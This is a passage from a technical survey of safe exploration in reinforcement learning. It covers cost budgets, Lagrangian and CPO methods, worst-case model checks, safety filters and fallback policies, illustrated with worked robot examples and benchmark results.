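The methods that grow a safe region mostly try to keep the agent within fixed limits at all times, and they have worked best on small systems. Other methods let the agent cause some harm as long as the expected total stays below a threshold, a looser requirement that is easier to combine with large neural networks. If the agent knew the dynamics, it could check this by simulating each policy before running it. Since it doesn't, it can learn several models that all fit its data and run a policy only if the expected harm stays below the threshold in every model.

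### A budget for harm

Researchers usually state this problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, dynamics and rewards as before, plus a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a cost budget $d$. The agent looks for

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward. For the walking robot, the cost might be 1 for every step in which it touches the furniture. A budget of 25 then allows 25 such steps per episode on average.

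With a budget of 25 contacts, engineers don't have to choose a penalty to subtract from the reward for each contact. Suppose a fast route earns 20 points with 40 contacts, a slow route earns 12 points with 10 contacts, and standing still earns nothing and touches nothing. If each contact subtracts $w$ points, the robot takes the slow route only if $w$ is between about 0.27 and 1.2. With a smaller penalty it keeps hitting the furniture, and with a larger one it never moves. Ray and colleagues argue that engineers cannot work out the right penalty before training.

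Critics object that designers can get the cost function wrong as easily as the reward function, so a cost budget only replaces the problem of specifying rewards with that of specifying costs. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs from human feedback, as it can learn rewards. They also expect costs to carry over better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

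### Rare disasters within an average

The delivery robot's unknown route had a 5% chance of a loss of 200. If we count that loss as the cost, the expected cost per trip is 10, so a budget of 10 permits the route. The same budget would also permit a route that scratches the robot's paint on every trip, at a cost of 10 each time.

Other constraints can distinguish between these routes. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a large cost, for example to 1% for costs of 100 or more, which rules out the first route but not the second. A constraint can also limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst outcomes. Over the worst 10% of trips, the first route has an average cost of 100, because half of those trips end in the loss, while the second still has a cost of 10. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) describes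 WCSAC, an algorithm that uses this measure. But an agent can estimate the worst outcomes only if its data or model contains them, and the robot could easily make 20 trips without an accident.

Most of the work described below limits only the average cost across runs. Vignola and colleagues state that their guarantee does not keep the cost of each run below $d$.

### Breaking the budget on the way to meeting it

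The most common algorithms adjust the penalty during training. These *Lagrangian* methods maximise $J_r - \lambda J_c$ and update the penalty $\lambda$ according to how far the cost is from the budget:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

For the robot with the three routes, suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero and $\alpha = 0.001$. The fast route exceeds the budget by 15 contacts, so each update adds 0.015 to $\lambda$. The robot runs 18 policies that break the budget before $\lambda$ passes 0.27 and it switches to the slow route. That route is 15 contacts under the budget, so the next update subtracts 0.015 and the robot returns to the fast route. From then on it alternates between the two and averages exactly 25 contacts, but every second policy breaks the budget.

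Real policies change more gradually than this, but the delay remains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the penalty is still adapting. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that starting with a high penalty to avoid this may make the agent learn too slowly.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy close to the budget, including those during training. Their algorithm, CPO, uses data from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of similar policies. It then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that meet the budget and whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$. If the agent carries out this step exactly, the cost of the next policy satisfies

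$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J_c$ is a discounted cost, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking one action from the new policy. The last term can be very large. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, it is 140. If each time step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information. Reducing the term to 1 would require a limit $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller, and the agent would learn very slowly. The practical algorithm also solves for each policy update only approximately.

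Safety Gym tested how well this works. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three simulated robots with three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of obstacles. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard or knocking a vase. The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, with three seeds each, relative to unconstrained PPO.

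| Algorithm | Reward | Final cost above the budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget but gave up most of the reward. CPO earned much more, but its excess over the budget was 59% of that of an algorithm that ignored safety. Ray and colleagues, who included Achiam, the CPO paper's lead author, called this surprising. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that CPO broke the constraint in all four of its test tasks and attributed this to approximation errors.

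Researchers have since moved to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a larger set of tasks, including some with several robots acting together and some with agents that see only camera images. Its results are more favorable to CPO's family of algorithms, which did worse than others at running under a speed limit but better at navigation tasks with stricter safety requirements. Researchers now use CPO mainly as a baseline. *CSPO* (2026), for example, compares a new method with 11 older ones, including CPO and a 2025 successor called C-TRPO, on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

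A newer benchmark does not by itself make exploration safer. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that many comparisons are based only on the reward and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues recommended also reporting the cost per step over all of training, as in the last column of the table. That measure counts accidents early in training, but it can hide large swings from one policy to the next.

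### Checking the worst model

None of these algorithms uses a dynamics model, so they discover that a policy is too costly by running it. An agent with a model can simulate the policy first. To allow for errors in the model, it can require

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_n$ is the set of all dynamics that are consistent with the data before episode $n$, and $J_c(\pi,f)$ is the expected cost if $f$ is correct. If the set contains the true dynamics, the policy also meets the budget in reality, the first time the robot tries it.

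Suppose five models predict that a new gait will cause 2, 3, 4, 5 and 46 contacts per episode. The average is 12, well within a budget of 25, but the gait fails the requirement because one model that fits the data predicts 46.

As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) applied this idea to three Safety Gym tasks in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*. The agent saw only images. Their method, CERL, stayed within the budget throughout, while CPO took about 1.5 million steps to get within it, which would be more than eight hours for a robot that acts fifty times a second.

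The comparison also included LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm that also checks the worst model but enforces the budget with a form of Lagrangian penalty. LAMBDA took about as long as CPO to become safe. CERL instead adds a *log barrier* to the reward, $\eta \log(d - \text{worst cost})$, where $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a small weight. With a budget of 25, the logarithm is 0 at a worst cost of 24, −2.3 at 24.9 and −4.6 at 24.99. It falls without limit as the worst cost approaches the budget, so the agent avoids getting close. The paper credits much of the improvement to the log barrier. Requiring safety in the worst model therefore isn't enough if the agent runs policies before it has finished enforcing the requirement.

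### Adding uncertainty to the cost

Finding the worst of infinitely many models is usually impractical. A cheaper approach is to keep one model and charge the agent extra wherever that model is uncertain. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the cost $c(s,a)$ with

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\beta\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ is an upper limit on the model's error at that state and action, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on future cost. They prove that the inflated cost under the model is at least as high as the true cost in reality, so a policy that meets the budget with the inflated cost is safe. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they also give a formula for $u$:

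$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)} \ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

There are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$. With a slightly larger penalty, the guarantee covers every policy during training.

The formula is far too conservative to use. In a grid with 64 cells and four moves, with $\delta = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, $\beta$ is 100. After about 8,000 trials of every move in every cell, $u$ is 0.1 and the penalty is still 9.9 per step, nearly ten times the highest real cost. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 would take nearly eight billion trials of every move in every cell.

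Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that satisfies such a strict condition. In practice, they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ and adjust $\kappa$ after each episode, raising it if the real cost was above the budget and lowering it if the cost was below. In 100 randomly generated grids, the agent never ran a policy that broke the budget. But the guarantee no longer holds, and the rule has the same weakness as a Lagrangian penalty, because caution decreases while costs stay under the budget and increases only after an episode exceeds it.

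The results on harder tasks were mixed. On a HalfCheetah with a speed limit, the method broke the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 episodes. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty took about 1,000 episodes to reach a similar reward and broke the limit in 108 of them. In a car-racing game where the agent received only images and had to avoid skidding altogether, the method skidded in 93 of 200 episodes. The Lagrangian method skidded in 101 episodes and then stopped skidding, but its score stayed below zero.

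### Exploring first and earning reward later

Wendl and colleagues warned that caution alone can leave an agent stuck with its first safe policy. The walking robot would keep shuffling, and more data about the shuffle would do little to show that a faster gait is safe.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) solves this by splitting learning into two phases. In the first, the agent ignores the reward. Among the policies that meet the budget in every plausible model, it runs the one that passes through the most epistemic uncertainty, so its objective is an uncertainty bonus alone. In the second, it maximises reward, still within the budget in every plausible model.

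The theoretical version adds a policy to the safe set if it is similar enough to one already there. Suppose the shuffle has a worst-case cost of 15 and the budget is 25. The robot can add any gait whose actions are similar enough to the shuffle's that it could cost at most 10 more. More data about the shuffle might reduce its worst-case cost to 5 without any change to the gait itself. The robot could then add gaits that differ more from the shuffle, as long as they could cost at most 20 more.

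As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs meets the budget. After a finite number of episodes, the agent also finds a policy nearly as good as any it can reach through such steps. The theorem uses the kind of Gaussian process bound described earlier and a starting set of safe policies. The number of episodes it requires grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length $T$, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

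With Gaussian process models, the agent explored a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart for ten episodes each without any safety violations. A version that planned with only the average model was unsafe on both. Being cautious lowered the agent's reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks. They replaced the worst model with a penalty like the one Ma and colleagues use, and tuned its size by hand, so the theorem no longer applies. On Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25, this version exceeded the budget much less than CPO and LAMBDA, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. When they made rewards rare, it did far better than an agent that pursued only the reward, and exceeded the budget only once across the three tasks.

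Restricting exploration can even make it faster. In a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, the restricted agent learned enough in a million steps of exploration. An unrestricted agent needed 1.25 million, probably because it also spent time learning about dangerous states that a safe policy never visits.

### Drawing complete models at random

The first phase of ActSafe lasts for a fixed number of episodes and earns little reward. The theorem also does not cover ActSafe's practical version, because that version approximates the worst model. Vignola and colleagues address both problems in Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), which checks each policy against a finite set of randomly drawn models.

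The agent starts with a Gaussian process that represents its prior knowledge. It draws $M$ functions from it, each of which is a complete guess about the dynamics in every state. It keeps the same $M$ models throughout learning, but after each episode it clips their predictions to the range that the data still allow:

$$f_n^m(z) = \text{clip}\big(f_{n-1}^m(z),\ \mu_n(z) - \beta_n\sigma_n(z),\ \mu_n(z) + \beta_n\sigma_n(z)\big).$$

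Suppose one model predicts that the robot will tilt 9 degrees on wet tile, and new data show that the true average tilt is between 1 and 5 degrees. The agent clips that prediction to 5 and leaves another model's prediction of 3 unchanged. If the range is correct, clipping never moves a prediction further from the truth, because any true value between 1 and 5 is closer to 5 than to 9.

With enough draws, at least one model will probably be close to the real dynamics everywhere, with an error of at most $\zeta$ in each state variable. Even a small error can change the predicted cost, so the agent sets aside part of the budget and requires

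$$J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \ \text{ for every } m, \qquad \Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ is the size of the random noise in the dynamics. The true cost can exceed the close model's prediction by at most the reserve $\Delta_\zeta$, so if that prediction is at most $d - \Delta_\zeta$, the true cost is at most $d$. The agent doesn't need to identify the close model, because the policy has to meet this limit in every plausible model.

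The reserve can use up much of the budget. With one state variable, 100 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, a reserve of 1 requires the model's error to be at most a ten-thousandth of the noise. With 1,000 steps, the error would have to be at most a millionth of the noise.

### Exploration as a requirement

SBSRL has no separate exploration phase and adds no bonus to the reward. Each policy must instead pass through at least a minimum amount of uncertainty, $d_\sigma$:

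$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge d_\sigma.$$

The agent picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet this requirement and the budget. The following table gives invented values for four of the walking robot's policies, with a tightened budget of 24 and a minimum uncertainty of 2.

| Policy | Predicted reward | Highest cost in any model | Uncertainty |
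|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Walk | 9 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Walk across the wet tile | 4 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Trot | 15 | 46 | 6.0 |

The trot is too risky and the shuffle teaches the robot too little, so the robot walks. It would also walk if it were choosing only for reward and safety, so exploring doesn't reduce its reward here. Once the uncertainty of walking has fallen below 2, the robot has to cross the tile. When no safe policy reaches the minimum, exploration ends and the robot takes the safe policy with the highest reward.

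With a bonus for uncertainty, the robot's choice depends on the bonus's weight. At 2 points per unit of uncertainty, walking scores 14 and crossing the tile scores 12, so the robot walks. At 4 points per unit, walking scores 19 and crossing scores 20, so the robot crosses the tile straight away, although walking would also have taught it something.

In practice, Vignola and colleagues tune the minimum. Exploration ends early if it is too high, because no safe policy can reach it, and the robot learns more slowly if it is too low. Neither mistake affects safety in theory, because the budget is a separate requirement.

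With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the agent runs meets the budget, exploration ends after finitely many episodes, and the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The guarantee can fail if the Gaussian process bounds are wrong or if no drawn model is close to the truth, each of which has probability at most $\delta$.

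### How many models the guarantee needs

The number of models follows from a simple calculation. Suppose a random draw is close to the truth in one state variable with probability at least $e^{-q}$. The draws for different variables are independent, so a model is close in all $d_x$ variables with probability at least $e^{-q d_x}$. The chance that all $M$ models miss is then at most $(1-e^{-q d_x})^M$. For this to be no more than $\delta$, the agent needs

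$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-q d_x}\right)}, \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta).$$

The first part of $q$ depends on $B$, the limit on how complicated the dynamics can be relative to the prior guess. The second part, $\phi(\zeta)$, grows as the required error $\zeta$ shrinks. For $\delta = 0.05$ and $q = 3$, the formula gives the following numbers.

| State variables | Models needed |
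|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 1,208 |
| 3 | About 24,000 |
| 4 | About 488,000 |
| 7 | About 4 billion |

These numbers give 95% confidence that one model is close. The safety guarantee also depends on the Gaussian process bounds, so it holds with only 90% probability.

An exponent of 3 is also optimistic. The safety margin that dropped from 1 to −1 over 0.4 length scales had a norm of at least 5.1. For dynamics that change as abruptly, $\tfrac{1}{2}B^2$ alone is 13, and a single state variable needs more than 1.3 million models. The engineer can use fewer models by accepting a larger error $\zeta$, but the agent then has to set aside more of its budget.

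Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes and five in those with neural networks. They describe the formula as a worst-case bound and say that far fewer models were enough in practice. With $q = 3$ and two state variables, as for a pendulum, the formula guarantees only a 7% chance that one of 30 models is close. With four state variables, as for a pole on a cart, it guarantees only a 0.02% chance.

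A handful of models can be enough, probably because the agent needs only one that is pessimistic enough about the policy it is considering. If each randomly drawn friction value has an even chance of being lower than the real one, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five is lower. When at least one is lower, a car that can stop in all five models can also stop on the real road, even if none of the five values is close to the real one. In a complicated task, though, the agent compares thousands of policies, and it may find one that looks safe in all five models because they share a mistake.

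No theorem therefore applies to the practical agent. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge this for the neural network version, which they call an empirical heuristic. Even their main Gaussian process experiments used a shortcut that the theory does not cover, in which the agent draws each step of a simulation independently instead of following one complete model.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

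In the Gaussian process experiments, the agent had to swing up a pendulum with a limit on its speed, and a pole on a cart with a limit on the cart's position. Across five random seeds, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that enforced the budget only on the average model exceeded it in both tasks. This supports the main idea, since the two versions differed in whether they accounted for the model's uncertainty. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

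The neural network version stayed within the budget in five larger simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Vignola and colleagues trained it 25 times on each task, from five different starting models. MBPO, which has no special safety measures, exceeded the budget in some tasks. SBSRL also earned more reward than SOOPER, a safe method that can switch to a cautious policy.

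They then tried SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to a goal. The car acted sixty times a second. Its controls responded with a delay, so the agent also received recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in total. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. Before the agent took over, a safe but slow policy collected 25,000 steps of data, or about seven minutes of driving.

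The agent then drove for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. On average, SBSRL improved on the first policy and stayed within the budget throughout. The version that used only the average prediction had higher costs during training. This is encouraging evidence that the idea works on hardware, but three seeds are too few to show how often it fails. Even if none of the 225 episodes had included a serious collision, the true rate could be as high as 1.3% per episode (at 95% confidence, if the episodes were independent).

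### Why a learner needs prior knowledge

Every guarantee in this section requires some knowledge of the dynamics before learning starts. Vignola et al. and As et al. both call safe exploration without any such knowledge *ill-posed*, meaning the problem as stated has no solution.

It can be impossible for a policy to be safe under every plausible model, and this is easiest to see at the first step. A robot might be switched on with no information about where it is. In one plausible model, it stands at the edge of a stairwell, and moving would destroy it. In another, it stands on a railway line, and staying still would destroy it. The robot has no data to tell the two apart, so no policy is safe in both, and a better algorithm wouldn't supply the missing information.

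SBSRL therefore assumes that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics that the prior knowledge allows. The engineer has to choose how wide a range to allow. For the car 15 m from a wall, a range that includes every possible friction coefficient, even 0, is certain to contain the real one, but then no speed is safe in every model and the car can't move. If the range starts at 0.5, the car can drive at 12.1 m/s, but if the real coefficient is 0.2, it will hit the wall at 9.4 m/s, even though its policy satisfies the budget in every model in the range.

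Prior knowledge can come from a simulator, human demonstrations or earlier data from the same machine, but collecting it may itself be dangerous. ActSafe's image-based agent began by collecting data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, which would take more than an hour on a robot that acts fifty times a second. ActSafe justifies this as a period that engineers could supervise in a controlled setting. In SBSRL's larger simulated tasks, the initial data came from a policy that might have been unsafe. The race car is a better example for real use because its initial data came from a safe policy, but this required already having a policy that could drive the car safely.

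## Correcting unsafe actions and falling back to a safe policy

A safe policy, like the one that collected the initial data for SBSRL's race car, can also serve as a backup while the agent learns. Several methods let the agent propose any action, then check it before the machine carries it out. If the action looks dangerous, a safety filter corrects it, a trusted policy takes over, or the agent asks a person what to do.

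### Noise around a trusted behaviour

An early version of this idea comes from García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, work they first published in 2012. They start with a *baseline behaviour*, a controller that does the task safely but not very well. The agent copies it by storing examples, each of which pairs a state with the action that the baseline took there. In a new state $s$, the agent looks for the nearest stored state $s_i$ and counts the new state as known if

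$$\min_i \|s - s_i\| \le \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a distance that the engineer chooses. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$. In an unknown state, the baseline behaviour takes over until the agent is back in a known one. After an episode that went about as well as the best so far, the agent updates its examples with what it did. The known region gradually shifts towards better ways of doing the task.

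García and Fernández call $\sigma$ the *risk parameter*. Without noise, the agent finds no better actions than those it has copied, but a lot of noise takes it far beyond the known states and makes it more likely to fail.

García and Fernández's hardest physical test was a simulated helicopter that had to hover in place in the wind. It had 12 state variables and four controls, and each episode lasted up to 6,000 steps. A copy made only by recording the baseline still crashed continuously after 100 episodes and 600,000 examples, because small errors carried it into states with no similar example. They then let the baseline take over in unknown states during the copying stage too, and stored only those states. The resulting copy did not crash and used fewer than 50,000 examples.

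The table shows average rewards per episode. The last three rows are averages over 5,000 episodes of learning. Scores closer to zero mean that the helicopter stayed closer to its target.

| Controller | Average reward per episode | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the baseline, no noise | −85,000 | None |
| Noise of 0.0009 | −36,000 | None |
| Noise of 0.009 | −15,000 | Few |
| Evolutionary method | −14,000 | Many more |

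The evolutionary method had won a 2009 competition on this task. García and Fernández's agent scored nearly as well with far fewer crashes, although its crashes came later in learning. Increasing the noise further caused more crashes without improving the reward.

The method treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe, which is only roughly right. When the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, some states it had copied from the baseline were already close to failure, and slight changes to the actions there made the pole fall. The runs with high noise had 243 failures, more than half of them in the first third of training.

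### The smallest change that makes an action acceptable

A safety filter replaces an unacceptable action with the closest acceptable one:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_a \|a - \pi(s)\| \quad \text{subject to } a \text{ being acceptable in state } s.$$

Acceptable proposals pass through unchanged, so the agent can explore freely until it comes close to danger.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use a particularly simple test. Suppose $c$ is a quantity that has to stay below a limit $C$, such as the tilt of a robot's body. A neural network estimates how strongly each motor command affects this quantity over the next step. If $g$ is the list of these effects, the predicted value is $c + g \cdot a$, and the closest acceptable action is

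$$a_{\text{safe}} = a - \max\left(0,\ \frac{c + g\cdot a - C}{g \cdot g}\right) g.$$

For example, suppose a robot with two motors is tilted by 8 degrees and has a limit of 10. A full command to the first motor adds 3 degrees, and a full command to the second adds 1. The agent proposes 0.9 and 0.3, which would tilt the robot to $8 + 2.7 + 0.3 = 11$ degrees. The excess is 1 and $g \cdot g = 10$, so the filter subtracts 0.3 from the first command and 0.1 from the second. It changes the first command more because that motor has more effect on the tilt. With the corrected commands, 0.6 and 0.2, the predicted tilt is exactly 10 degrees.

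This takes almost no time to compute, but the formula is exact only when at most one limit is active, and it accounts only for the next step. A car driving towards a wall at 10 m/s and choosing an action 50 times a second moves 20 cm per step. A filter that only checked whether the next step ends in a collision would not intervene until the car was within 20 cm of the wall.

A filter can look further ahead by planning. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter that searches for a plan of several steps whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. Five neural networks each predict a region that should contain the system after every step. The plan must keep all five regions within the limits and end in a set of states where a backup controller should be able to keep the system safe.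 If the search fails, the filter follows the rest of the previous plan, as in Koller and colleagues' method.

Gronauer and colleagues tested their filter on four simulated systems. It needed only 8,000 steps of data from a safe controller, or less than three minutes at fifty steps a second. It broke the limits much less often than the other methods, including CPO. Dalal and colleagues' linear filter did comparably well only on a drone, even though its initial training data deliberately included violations. Adding a rough physical model with parameters wrong by 20% cut the new filter's violations by a further factor of about ten.

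The search failed on at most 2% of steps on most systems, but on about 39% in the worst case, a two-jointed arm. If it fails too many times in a row, the old plan runs out. The filter then turns its limits into heavy penalties, so it no longer rules out unsafe actions. Because the calculations were slow, Gronauer and colleagues used very small networks, with at most 20 units per layer, and put limits on at most two state variables.

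### Learning a filter inside the agent's own model

Eisele and colleagues avoid planning at every step by training a second neural network to act as the filter. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, tries to keep the agent in viable states, from which it can still avoid failure. It learns which states are viable by using an ensemble model of the dynamics, where mistakes do no damage.

In each state, the filter network draws a flat boundary through the space of possible actions and permits only the actions on one side:

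$$w \cdot a \ge b.$$

A proposal on the wrong side moves to the nearest point on the permitted side. The network does not output $w$ and $b$ separately. It outputs one vector $u$ with a length between 0 and 1, from which

$$w = \frac{u}{\|u\|}, \qquad b = (2\|u\| - 1)\,\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $w$'s components. The direction of $u$ shows which actions are permitted, and its length shows how strict the filter is. With a single motor and commands from −1 to 1, the length is simply the share of commands that the filter rules out. If $u = 0.1$, the filter permits everything from −0.8 to 1. If $u = 0.5$, it permits only positive commands, and if $u = -0.9$, only commands below −0.8.

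When Eisele and colleagues had the network learn $w$ and $b$ directly, as an earlier method did, instead of this compact description, it never became a reliable filter. A single flat boundary is a simplification that fits systems where the motor commands affect the motion linearly.

The filter network learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward of 1 for every simulated step in which the system is safe and the ensemble is certain enough about what happens next. If the system fails or the uncertainty passes a threshold, the simulation ends with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Entering uncertain territory therefore costs as much as an actual failure. If the simulation ends after $T$ steps, the total discounted reward is

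$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is about −81 if the filter keeps the system safe for 10 steps, 0 for 69 steps and 73 for 200 steps. A filter could score well by forbidding almost everything, so training also includes a small penalty on the length of $u$. Without this penalty, the filter was still safe, but the agent performed worse.

The whole algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It fits the ensemble to all the data so far.
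2. It trains the filter in the ensemble, against both the agent's latest policy and pure random noise. Many simulations start shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter most needs practice.
3. It trains the agent's policy with the filter switched on, partly in simulation and partly in the real environment. The agent loses reward whenever the filter changes its action, so it learns to propose acceptable actions itself.
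4. It adds the new real data to the rest and starts again.

The filter becomes less restrictive as data accumulate, because the ensemble is certain about a larger region. At first, it would keep the walking robot off a wet tile. Later, the robot could move onto the tile, but only as far as the networks' predictions agreed, and each round of data might let it go a little further.

Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In the first, CartPole, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track without dropping the pole or leaving the track. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per seed during training. In the second, Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors had to walk without tipping over or letting its body get too low or too high.

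On CartPole and Walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures than PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, an earlier learned filter called DH-RL, or Infoprop without a safety mechanism. It earned the most reward of the safe methods on CartPole and about as much as Lagrangian PPO on Walker. Infoprop earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

These failure counts leave out any failures during initial data collection, which took Dyna-SAuR 30,000 steps on CartPole and four million on Walker. At fifty steps a second, four million steps would take about 22 hours. Eisele and colleagues collected these data without safety constraints, using controllers with added noise and replacing every second action with a random one. A real walking robot would probably fall many times in the process. The comparison is still reasonably fair, because Lagrangian PPO and DH-RL had the same number of practice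 steps before counting began.

Walker's reward also stopped improving early, and its certain region expanded less than CartPole's. Eisele and colleagues see this as a sign that the method does not explore efficiently when there are many state variables.

Dyna-SAuR has no formal safety guarantee, as Frauenknecht and colleagues point out, because it learns the filter from a finite sample of simulations. Training stops when the filter no longer improves in simulation, regardless of how safe it is. Even a perfectly learned filter would be only as reliable as the ensemble's predictions. In a check on CartPole, every tested prediction in the certain region was accurate for the first five models of one run. But the check covered only two slices of a four-dimensional state space and tested predictions only one step ahead, while the filter relies on much longer simulations.

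Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe an alternative called UPSi, which plans at every step, as Gronauer and colleagues' filter does. It uses the ensemble to calculate which states the system could reach and rejects plans that enter uncertain regions. A simplified version substantially reduced failures during training.

### Handing over before the budget runs out

A filter makes small corrections to the agent's own actions. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, instead switches to a *fallback policy*, a cautious policy trained in advance from a simulator or old data. SOOPER uses a cost budget, and the difficulty is deciding when to switch.

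Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $c_k$ is the cost at step $k$, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected future cost if the agent takes its proposed action $a_t$ and the fallback policy controls every later step. SOOPER makes this estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever its dynamics model is uncertain. The agent takes $a_t$ if $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

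For example, suppose the walking robot has a budget of 25 contacts with the furniture, with no discounting, and has made 12 so far. If the estimate for the next action is 10, the total is 22 and the robot continues. If the estimate is 15, the total is 27, which is over budget, so the fallback policy takes over.

The rule keeps the expected cost within the budget, provided that the estimate of the fallback policy's cost is high enough. The fallback policy alone meets the budget at the start, and SOOPER lets the agent take an action of its own only if the fallback policy could then finish the episode on the remaining budget. The agent can also use whatever the fallback policy would leave unspent. If the fallback policy would cause at most 5 contacts, the robot can risk up to about 20 more while it explores, which lets it visit states that the fallback policy would avoid.

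The rule becomes less restrictive with experience, like Dyna-SAuR's filter. More data reduce the uncertainty penalty, so an action's estimate might fall from 15 to 12. The total would then be 24, and the robot could take the action.

The agent learns its own policy in simulations that end wherever the fallback policy would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would earn from there. If this estimate is 6 points, the agent learns to avoid the handover when it can safely earn 9 by another route, and to accept it when it can earn only 4. A bonus for uncertainty encourages the agent to collect data that could relax the rule. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER does not need a separate exploration phase without reward.

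Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy meets the budget. They also limit the *cumulative regret*, which is the total reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\big) \le O\!\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right).$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average reward lost per episode goes to zero. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so it doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses while learning.

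The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, with known limits like those for Gaussian processes. It also makes the strong assumption that, in every state, the fallback policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The penalty in the theorem is also very large. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, there are four state variables, the cost is at most 1 per step and the confidence factor $\beta$ is 2. If the uncertainty is as large as the random noise in the dynamics, the penalty adds 594 to the cost of a step. Uncertainty of about 1/2,400 of the noise at each step is enough to use up a whole budget of 25. The practical version uses the disagreement of an ensemble of neural networks instead of a proven bound, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

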